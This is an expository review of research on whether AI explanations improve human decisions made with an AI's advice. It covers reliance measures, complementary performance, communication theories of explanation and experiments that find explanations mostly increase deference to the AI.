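# Explanations as communication between people and AI in joint decisions: the claim and the evidence

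## What happens when a person decides with an AI's advice?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a doctor might read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer might see a predicted risk of default before deciding whether to approve a loan. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, notes that organisations often keep a person in charge for reasons of safety, ethics and law. The tasks in the surveyed experiments range from predicting whether a defendant will reoffend to recommending recipes for imaginary aliens.

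When an AI's answer looks odd and comes without an explanation, the person has little basis for judging it. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods for showing why a system produced its answer. Many of them expect these explanations to improve people's decisions, because they should help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Testing that expectation takes some care, since "better" decisions can mean several things, and in practice one can improve without the others.

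### The arrangement

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which an AI recommends an answer for one case, possibly with an explanation, and a person then makes the final decision. Suppose the person must decide whether a hotel review is fake, and the AI recommends the answer "deceptive". The screen may also show a confidence score, which is the AI's stated probability that this recommendation is correct. Some systems instead show their overall accuracy, which is the same for every case. The person weighs the recommendation and any score or explanation against their own reading of the review, then decides.

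In most experiments, the participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's recommendation, then confirms or changes the answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used some version of it. The first answer records what the person thought before the AI had any influence. Asking for it also makes the experiment a little different from ordinary use, where people often see the recommendation before they have made up their minds.

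### Four explanations of one recommendation

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) ran an early experiment on the hotel-review task, which has become standard. Their data set holds 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and online crowdworkers wrote fake reviews for the other half. People are about as accurate as chance at telling the two kinds apart. Lai and Tan's classifier, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, got 87% of unseen reviews right.

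A feature-importance explanation marks the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's recommendation. Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, and in one version used darker shades for larger weights. Such highlights can be hard to interpret. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used them on the same kind of review, and in one case the word "is" was marked as a sign that the review was genuine.

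Lai and Tan also tried explanation by similar examples. They showed the review in question alongside the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the classifier's training data, and left the participant to compare them. This takes more reading, and the participant has to work out which similarities matter.

A contrastive explanation explains why the AI gave its answer rather than the alternative the person has in mind. Twenty-four of Haduong and Smith's participants reported checking reviews for grammar, typos and punctuation. Suppose one of them leans towards "genuine" because a review is full of typos. A contrastive explanation might be that the typos fit a human guest, but the review never describes where anything was in the room. (The example is invented, but Lai and Tan note that fake reviews tend to be vaguer about spatial layout.) There is only one contrast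 to draw here because a review has two possible labels. If a doctor is considering a case with twenty possible diagnoses, somebody has to choose the alternative, and a poor choice means the explanation won't address the doctor's question.

The fourth kind is the rationale, an argument for the answer in ordinary language. Haduong and Smith generated rationales by asking ChatGPT to explain, in under 50 words, why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive. In one rationale, ChatGPT called a review deceptive because it "overly praises the hotel without mentioning any potential downsides".

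That rationale had nothing to do with how the recommendation was produced, though it sounds like a reason. A separate classifier had chosen the label, and ChatGPT wrote a rationale for whichever label the prompt contained. Haduong and Smith point out that the same review could have received a rationale for either label. The rationales therefore lacked faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what led the model to its answer.

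Explanations can be more or less faithful to the model. Lai and Tan's highlights used the classifier's own weights, so they were accurate but incomplete, since they showed only ten of the words that contributed to the classifier's score. The experiment in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used a neural network, which cannot be reduced to a list of word weights. Its highlights came from LIME, which approximates a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single case. An unfaithful explanation may still be useful, since excessive praise could be a real sign of a fake review even if the classifier didn't rely on it. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the person check the answer.

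### Scoring the decisions

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. It does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right. A person shows appropriate reliance by following correct recommendations and overruling wrong ones. The result is called complementary performance when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

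These measures can give different results. Suppose there are 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 80 of them, and the person would also get 80 right working alone.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 84 | 84 |
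| Cases of underreliance | 8 | 4 |
| Cases of overreliance | 8 | 12 |
| Recommendations followed in all | 80 | 88 |

Accuracy is 84 in both columns, and both count as complementary performance because 84 is higher than 80. The explanations made the person more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which corrected four decisions and spoiled four others. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect. If the AI's mistakes are the more harmful ones (a missed tumour, for example), the second column is worse.

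The tie depends on how good the AI is. With two possible answers, overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, so

accuracy = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *o*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its correct recommendations that the person follows, and *o* the share of its wrong ones that the person overrules. The explanations moved *f* from 0.90 to 0.95 and *o* from 0.60 to 0.40. Keep those habits and make the AI right 90% of the time, and accuracy rises from 87% to 89.5%, though the AI alone would now do better than the pair. Make the AI right only half the time and accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. Haduong and Smith chose their 24 test reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, although their classifier's accuracy was 86%. A balanced sample like that gives researchers enough AI mistakes to study. It also means that the accuracy they report does not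 carry over directly to the same system in normal use.

Counting cases this way also can't show whether the AI influenced a person who would have given the same answer anyway. To address this, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two ratios that include only cases where either the person or the AI starts out right and the other wrong. Among cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Among cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer.

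Calculating the ratios requires the person's first answers, which the table leaves out. Suppose the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and the person never abandons an answer the AI agrees with. Then both are right at first in 64 cases, both are wrong in 4, and each alone is right in 16. Without explanations, the person switches to the correct answer in 8 of the 16 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps the correct answer in 12 of the 16 where only the person is right, for ratios of 0.50 and 0.75. With explanations, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.50. In 4 of the 8 cases of overreliance without explanations, the person was already wrong and the AI agreed.

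Researchers have not settled on one scheme. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the plain categories, ten that used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two that asked whether the AI's influence had left people better or worse off. Measures with the same name can also be calculated differently. One formula for overreliance in their review counts only the cases where a person changed a right answer to a wrong one, and divides by all initial disagreements. This formula gives 12.5% overreliance for the first column of the example, whereas counting the 8 wrong recommendations followed out of 20 gives 40%. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same denominator.

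Fok and Weld have a more basic complaint, that grading reliance by outcomes penalises sensible behaviour. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI happens to be wrong. The usual definition calls this reliance inappropriate. Or suppose two loan applicants have identical files and receive identical recommendations, but one later defaults. By the same definition, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, with no way of telling the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy, and call reliance appropriate when a person follows an AI that they can expect to outperform them on the case at hand. This is fairer to the decision-maker but harder to measure, because someone must estimate how well the AI and the person can be expected to do. Most experiments grade outcomes, so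 "appropriate reliance" here means reliance judged by its outcome.

Relying on an AI exactly when it is right does not guarantee a good result. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both people can tell perfectly when it is right. Alone, one scores 80% and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, but their scores differ because they still have to find the right label themselves after rejecting a wrong one.

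### Why trust ratings measure something else

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the AI. This trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, which is behaviour, as Raees and Papangelis describe. A person may rate an AI highly because it keeps agreeing with them, or may distrust it but follow it because they have no alternative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at *r* = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Haduong and Smith found that participants who gave their AI adviser higher trust ratings were less likely to switch to its correct recommendations and more likely to resist its wrong ones.

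Even a perfect correlation would not settle the question, because a high rating does not show whether a person follows the AI at the right times or always. The rate of agreement, which Lai and Tan used as their measure of trust, has the same problem. In the 100-case example, it rises from 80 to 88 while accuracy stays the same. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses Lai and Tan's experiment using a measure of what the decisions were worth instead of the acceptance rate.

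### Is complementary performance the right goal?

When an AI is much more accurate than a person, the person can easily do better with its advice than alone. Someone who spots fake hotel reviews with 50% accuracy gains 37 percentage points by copying every label from an 87% accurate classifier. Complementary performance is a stricter test because it requires the pair to have a lower error rate than either the person or the AI alone. Copying can never achieve this, since each party must contribute something the other lacks. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) identifies two sources of complementarity: one party may have information that the other does not, or may be better at using information that both have. For example, a clerk judging a suspicious review may have stayed at the hotel and know things about it that the AI does not.

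Fok and Weld call complementary performance the "holy grail". Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat achieving it as the key challenge for AI in critical decisions. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that developers should judge AI systems in general by how well human–AI teams perform, because scoring an AI on its own makes replacing people the implicit aim.

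Critics object that the standard is purely relative, so a bad doctor and a bad AI meet it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. An average gain can also hide worse results for one group of patients. Nobody can compute the standard at the moment of decision, because it requires the correct answers, and it ignores the size of the gain and what was needed to achieve it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept these criticisms and add that the concept lacks a clear theoretical basis and that pairs rarely reach the standard in experiments.

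They reply by giving complementary performance a smaller role. They draw on reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, whether a patient should believe a diagnosis from a doctor working with an AI depends on whether that way of working usually produces sound diagnoses. A record of complementary performance is evidence that it does, as are proper validation, trained users and monitoring after each software update.

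Complementary performance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Ferrario and colleagues' clearest case is an AI that never errs. No pair can outperform it, yet a person who simply defers to it is part of a thoroughly reliable process. They also describe a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with a well-tested tool. She and the tool nearly always agree, and each further round of checking takes scarce time and needs documentation that will stand up in court, so the laboratory can reasonably decline to pursue the last fraction of a per cent in performance.

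To handle such cases, they multiply the effort the interaction takes by the improvement the institution demands per unit of effort, then subtract the result from the gain. In the 100-case example, the gain over the better party is four percentage points in both columns. If reading the explanations adds 30 seconds a case, the second column takes 50 minutes longer for the same gain, so it scores lower.

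The reply is convincing about the perfect AI, and it explains why a hospital might reasonably keep a pair that fails the strict test. It is less helpful in close cases, because Ferrario and colleagues offer no common scale for weighing a record of complementary performance against, say, good monitoring, and they leave the cost factor to each institution. Two hospitals with identical results could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Ferrario and colleagues accept this, provided that each hospital states and justifies the factor it used.

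## Why would explanations improve joint decisions?

Suppose a person reads a hotel review and thinks it is genuine, but the AI recommends labeling it deceptive. The recommendation alone doesn't help the person work out who is right, because it looks the same whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI adds that the review never describes the room, the person can reread the review to check this and decide how much it matters.

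The general argument for explanations has four premises:

1. The person and the AI make mistakes on different cases.
2. The recommendation alone does not show which of them is right when they disagree.
3. The explanation carries the missing information.
4. The person takes that information in and uses it selectively, following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

If all four hold, the pair should do better than either the person or the AI alone. On this view, the two use explanations to combine what they know. Ferrario and colleagues include a similar idea in their account of complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI to exchange information and allows them to reach an answer that neither proposed at first. The argument draws on the philosophy of language, social psychology and research on robot planning.

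### How much do shared mistakes cost?

Take the earlier example of 100 cases with two possible answers, where the person and the AI would each get 80 right alone. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so an explanation has something to settle. The number of disagreements depends on the error correlation, which measures how far their mistakes fall on the same cases. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. For error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and error correlation *ρ*,

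chance that both are wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

With two error rates of 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only one right | Score if the person settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 24 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 88 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 8 | 84 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

A person who tossed a coin at each disagreement would score 80 on average in every row. The most that explanations can add by settling disagreements therefore falls from 16 correct cases to none as the correlation rises. Explanations could still help where the person and the AI give the same wrong answer, if the AI's reasons were so poor that the person reconsidered.

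Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive limits for any rule that combines a person's answer with an AI's using each one's confidence. They argue that the pair can beat its better member only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold, which falls as the number of possible answers grows. For sorting images into 16 categories, they put the threshold at about 0.2. In their analysis of 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, combining the answers improved accuracy by 4.2% on average when the correlation was below the threshold. Above it, the gain was 0.3%, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

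These data support the view that shared mistakes shrink the benefit of deciding jointly, but the claim that no rule can help above the correlation threshold looks too strong. In Guo and colleagues' model, each party's confidence shows how strong its evidence was. Averaging the evidence of two equally accurate parties cancels some of the noise they don't share, so it should help whenever the correlation is below 1.

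Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study numerical estimates and find that correlation between a person's errors and an AI's matters most when the person is unsure how good the AI is. A person who knows exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth can benefit whenever the AI adds any information, even if their errors are correlated. But people rarely know this. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of a thousand experiments, but can run only a few of them to see how good the forecasts were.

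Byun and Wilder therefore look for a rule that is guaranteed to beat ignoring the AI, however good the AI turns out to be within the range the person considers plausible. Their rule isolates the part of the AI's estimate that the person's own estimate does not predict, and moves the person's estimate a small step in that direction. If the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's estimates have at least some minimum relationship with the truth, the step always reduces the average squared error. If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when

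*γ* < *δ* × *n*

where *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. The more their errors overlap, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person, before the advice is safe to use. Byun and Wilder see this as a shift from complementing people towards replacing them.

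They also measured the overlap for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between the model's errors and people's was 0.963. Some of that correlation probably comes from events nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong at once. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.216.

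Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to make the model's errors less like people's. The two sets of errors were negatively correlated (−0.338) only when they asked the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments. This prompt made the model's own forecasts less accurate (mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351), but combining them with the human forecasts worked slightly better than before. The combined error was about 6% below the lowest error the human forecasts could achieve alone.

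Whether a person and an AI err on different cases depends heavily on the task, so a developer would have to measure it for each one. A more accurate adviser is also not always more useful. Both sets of results concern pooling answers that the person and the AI have already reached, and Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude discussions in which the parties arrive at new ones. An explanation could do more than pooling by helping the person judge how far to trust the AI on a particular case when there is no track record to consult, or by pointing out a fact that changes the person's own reasoning.

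### Explanation as conversation

The idea that explaining is a kind of communication owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice. He argued that people in conversation cooperate and expect each other to follow four maxims. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Quantity means saying as much as the listener needs and no more, relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

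The psychologist Denis Hilton applied these maxims to explanation. He distinguished working out why something happened from explaining it to someone, a social act meant to fill a gap in that person's knowledge. A list of true causes can therefore be a bad explanation if the listener already knows them or asked about something else. Miller brought this work to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), a review that drew on more than 250 publications.

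In one experiment from Miller's review, people adapted their explanations to their listeners. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and explained the assault to someone else. Some believed the listener already knew about George's character, and others believed the listener knew the circumstances of the fight. Both groups tended to pick causes they thought the listener did not know about.

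Listeners rely on the maxims too. In another set of experiments, participants predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said they had chosen the facts at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are being told things for a reason. People may make the same assumption about a display that always highlights ten words. Someone who sees "is" highlighted in a hotel review may look for a meaning that isn't there and give less weight to the words that matter.

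Another source is the psychologist Herbert Clark's idea of common ground, the knowledge two people share and can build on when they talk. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, counts it among the most important concepts for explanations in language. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) suggests that a lack of common ground is one reason AI explanations fail, because ordinary users may not know enough about machine learning to connect an explanation with the model's behaviour.

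Miller concludes from this literature that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, they expect one or two causes out of many, and they fit their explanations to what they think the listener believes. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, point out that the contrast makes the explainer's job easier, because the explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it may be enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

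Applying this to AI advice raises a difficulty. Miller cites an example from the psychologists Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, "The water is hot because the central heating is on". This is an explanation to someone who already knows that the water is hot, but an argument that it must be hot to someone who doubts it. A person deciding whether to accept a recommendation is in the doubter's position, so the AI's explanation works as an argument for its answer. Following Grice's maxims would make that argument relevant and easy to understand, but it could still support a wrong answer.

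People may also be less critical of a source they think is neutral. Miller describes an experiment in which participants read an account of a car accident from either a bystander or one of the drivers. They later recalled false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, even when they had seen the correct facts first, but not those in the driver's account. If people think of an AI as a neutral bystander, they could accept its mistaken assumptions in the same way.

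### Correcting the person's picture of the task

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University turned the social view of explanation into an algorithm. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier planning systems for explaining plans in a "soliloquy", using only the system's own model of the task. In their alternative, model reconciliation, a plan puzzles a person because the person's model of the task differs from the AI's, so the AI explains the plan by correcting the differences that make it puzzling.

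Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Asked to carry a block to another place, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the toppling sees a wasted step. The AI therefore looks for the smallest set of corrections after which its plan is also the cheapest one in the person's picture. In symbols, if π is the plan, *M* the person's picture and *E* the set of corrections, it needs

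cost of π in (*M* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M* + *E*)

The algorithm searches through possible corrections, adding one at a time, until the condition holds. Here the only correction needed is that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving.

A short explanation can stop being enough when the person learns more about the robot. Suppose they learn that it must also crouch before moving, but don't know that tucking in the arm lowers the body automatically. The plan now seems to lack a step. A longer explanation, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking in the arm produces one, would remain sufficient after any further correction to the person's understanding. Designers therefore have to choose between telling people the minimum and telling them enough to prevent later confusion.

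Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, using a simulated search and rescue mission in a damaged building. They first asked 22 participants to play the robot and justify its route to a teammate with an outdated map. Participants with no limit on length mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly marked the smallest set of differences sufficient to justify the route, much as the algorithm would. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, some of which compared the route with one the teammate might have expected.

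Another 27 participants played the commander outside and judged whether the robot's route was the best available. They lost points for asking for an explanation, and those who asked usually judged correctly. This shows that people can understand explanations of this form, but not that they can use them to catch mistakes, because the robot's map was always the accurate one.

The theory as a whole has the same limit. In its basic form, the person's picture moves towards the AI's, never the reverse, although the 2017 paper allows that the person might negotiate instead of accepting the correction. If a loan officer and an AI disagree because the officer has missed the applicant's second loan, reconciliation solves the problem. But if the AI has counted one loan twice, correcting the officer to match its view makes the decision worse.

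Miller also disputes the group's claim that these explanations are contrastive, since they compare two models of the task rather than two answers a person has asked about. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, reply that the contrast is implicit, because a complete explanation shows that the plan is at least as good as any alternative the person could have in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the person a more active role, in which they ask a contrastive question that adds a constraint to the planning problem.

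### Explanations as a bridge

In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) apply the idea to joint decisions. They describe the hope that explanations will produce complementary performance, because a person who can examine the model's logic will recognise when a prediction is unfair, nonsensical or unreliable. They call explanations "a communicative device to humans" and complain that researchers have instead optimised them for numerical qualities such as brevity or closeness to the model.

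Lai and colleagues also concede that in 2020 they knew of no experiment in which explanations had significantly improved accuracy, except where people might just have deferred more to a model that was better than they were. They suspect that the explanations don't match the way people think about the task. Some models imitate a human skill, such as recognising an insult, while others find patterns that people don't know about. When a model relies on unfamiliar patterns, as seems to be the case in detecting fake reviews, people have little intuition to test its explanations against. Lai and colleagues propose training people in the patterns a model uses and designing explanations to fit how people reason.

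El-Assady and Moruzzi (2022), in *Which Biases and Reasoning Pitfalls do Explanations Trigger?*, describe the exchange in terms of a sender and a receiver. The sender has an intention and a strategy for explaining, and the receiver forms an impression of what the explanation does. The two can miscommunicate. With the hotel reviews, for example, a designer might highlight words to show what the classifier weighed. Even accurate highlights could mislead a reader who takes them as evidence that the review is fake.

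A further scheme divides the message into parts that a designer can change. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, made a deck of design cards covering four dimensions of an explanation:

- content, such as an example or a comparison between cases
- modality, such as a diagram or ordinary language
- frequency, such as once at a set moment or whenever the user asks
- direction, meaning whether information flows only to the user or both ways

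Lee and colleagues took the four dimensions from a theory that manufacturers communicate best with wholesalers and retailers when the communication suits the conditions of their relationship. Sixteen workers in healthcare, finance and management used the cards to design explanations for AI systems they already worked with. The sessions showed what these workers wanted, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

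All these accounts assume that an explanation helps distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, and that people will use it that way. Neither assumption is certain. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may make people more likely to accept a recommendation without revealing its real basis. On the second assumption, Chen, Liao and colleagues stress in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that decision-makers have to reconcile what the AI tells them with their own intuition.

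### What human teammates tell each other

The way people explain things to each other may show how explanations could help people and AI combine what they know. In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action*, Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) studied teams of two to four people in a simulated emergency. Each team had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects and carry them to a goal area. Every member had a sensor that sometimes misjudged whether an object was dangerous, and some sensors were more accurate than others. Members knew how reliable their own sensors were and could compare readings by text chat.

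The researchers recorded 2,607 messages over 20 sessions. Teams that sent more messages tended to collect fewer objects (a correlation of −0.28), presumably because typing takes time, but about as many dangerous ones (0.05). Dangerous objects tended to make up a larger share of what these teams collected (0.30), and Roig Vilamala and colleagues conclude that communication made the teams more accurate. With only 20 sessions, however, the 95% confidence interval for this last correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.66, so it could easily be chance. Larger teams may also have sent more messages, in which case team size could explain some of the pattern.

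Four researchers labelled 1,000 of the messages, and at least three agreed on the label for 61%. The most common type was an automatic report of everything a sensor had found, including the probability that its danger reading was correct. Confirmations were second, and messages about what someone was doing were third. No message was labelled by three or more researchers as asking for or giving a reason for an action. People discussed whether objects were dangerous by exchanging readings, and they hardly ever asked "why?".

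The teammates tried to pool what they knew, which partly supports the communication view. The result also suggests that a useful message may be a piece of evidence with a note on its reliability, rather than an account of anyone's reasoning. But the button for sending sensor reports made that kind of message unusually easy to send, and the teammates had different information from the start because their sensors were separate. A person and an AI reading the same loan file might have much less to tell each other.

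No AI took part in the experiment, and the teammates were equals, whereas in AI-assisted decisions one party advises and the other decides. The teammates could also assume that a colleague's message meant roughly what they would have meant by it, which is harder to assume of the words a classifier highlights. Roig Vilamala and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with robots in the teams to see whether people communicate with them differently.

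## Do people decide better when the AI explains itself?

In several early experiments, people given an AI's recommendations and explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But in nearly all of them, the AI alone did better than people with its help, so people could have improved simply by deferring to it. When researchers tested an AI that was about as accurate as its users, explanations produced no measurable improvement over showing only the AI's confidence score. In later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, the average benefit of explanations was at or close to zero.

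### Gains from deferring

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone labelled 51.1% of the reviews correctly. With the AI's help they got 74.6% right, and the AI alone got 87.0%.

The gain of 23.5 percentage points required no judgement about when to trust the AI. Suppose a participant copied the AI's label on a random 65% of the reviews and decided the rest unaided. The expected score would be

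0.65 × 87.0% + 0.35 × 51.1% ≈ 74.4%

which is almost exactly what people achieved. Anything that made them copy more often would have raised their accuracy further, even if it gave no hint of when the AI was wrong.

Lai and Tan's other comparisons fit this interpretation. Explanations shown without the AI's label improved accuracy only slightly, while showing the label improved it by more than 20% in relative terms. When people could see the label, adding an explanation led to about the same accuracy as adding a statement that the machine performed well. That statement contains no information about any particular review, so it can only help by making people defer to the AI more.

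*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern throughout the earlier literature. The table shows some of the results it collected. The last column divides the gain from the AI's help by the gap between the person and the AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
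| Fake hotel reviews (later experiment) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Judging the nutritional content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

In every row, people could have done as well by copying the AI some of the time at random. Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 experiment on book recommendations in which the person and the AI together probably did better than either alone. But the experiment did not compare the explanations with anything simpler, such as showing the book's title.

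Some of the early experiments also lacked a group that saw recommendations without explanations. In the later hotel-review experiment in the table, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) first trained people to recognise the patterns their classifier used. The training improved accuracy even without further help from the AI. But during the task, everyone who received a recommendation also saw highlighted words, so the results cannot separate the effect of the highlights from the effect of the advice.

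*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's recommendations, and people who also saw rules explaining those recommendations. Each rule listed a few facts about the case that were enough to produce the AI's answer, whatever the other facts were. On a task about people's incomes, the three groups scored 64%, 70% and 73%, according to figures that Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) compiled for a meta-analysis of experiments on explainable AI. Comparing only the first and last groups would show a nine-point gain from the AI with explanations. The explanations account for at most three of those points, and with 50 people per group, that difference could easily be chance. On a second task, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, accuracy was 63.9% with recommendations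 alone and 60.0% with explanations.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that people would gain no advantage by deferring to the AI. They first found that people working unaided could tell whether a review was positive or negative 87% of the time for beer reviews and 85% for book reviews. They then selected 50 reviews of each kind so that their classifier, a neural network, got 42 of each 50 right (84%). For a harder task, they took 20 logical reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI got 65% right, and people in a pilot got 67%.

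The researchers recruited 1,626 online crowdworkers across the three tasks. After excluding people who failed screening questions or answered carelessly, they report about 100 participants per condition. Their LSAT numbers are inconsistent, since 35% of 508 recruits passed the screening, which is far too few for groups of that size. Participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering and learned after each case whether they were right. On the review tasks, they earned a few cents for each correct decision and a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

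Besides a group working alone, there were up to five conditions, all of which included the recommendation and a confidence score:

- Confidence only, with no explanation.
- Top answer, which highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommended answer.
- Top two, which also highlighted the words that counted towards the other answer, in a different colour.
- Adaptive, which explained only the top answer when the AI was confident, and the top two when its confidence fell below the median.
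- Expert-written adaptive, in which a researcher chose the most convincing phrase for each answer.

The researchers could not find a way to generate reasonable explanations for the LSAT automatically, so people wrote all of them. One researcher condensed the preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences each, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. Participants in the top-two condition saw arguments for the AI's two leading answers.

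The confidence score made the baseline hard to beat, because people could already use it to tell where most of the AI's mistakes were likely to be. The AI misjudged seven of the 25 beer reviews on which it was less confident, and only one of the other 25. The book reviews split the same way. To improve on the baseline, an explanation had to give people information that the score didn't.

The next table gives the average accuracy in each condition. Bansal and colleagues present most of these results in charts, so the figures for people are approximate values from the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues.

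| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Confidence only | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Top answer | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| Top two | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Adaptive | 88% | 92% | – |
| Expert-written adaptive | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

In every condition, the person and the AI together did better than either did alone, a result that earlier experiments had rarely found. But no kind of explanation helped them significantly more than the AI's confidence score did.

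The beer-review result is precise enough to rule out a large benefit. People who saw the top-answer explanation scored one point lower than those who saw only the confidence score. With about 100 people in each group and standard deviations of 6 and 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −2.5 to +0.5 points. LSAT scores varied about twice as much, so explanations could have added two points there without the researchers detecting it.

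On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert-written explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores, although the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### Gains on some cases, losses on others

Bansal and colleagues also found that, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out, as in the earlier 100-case example.

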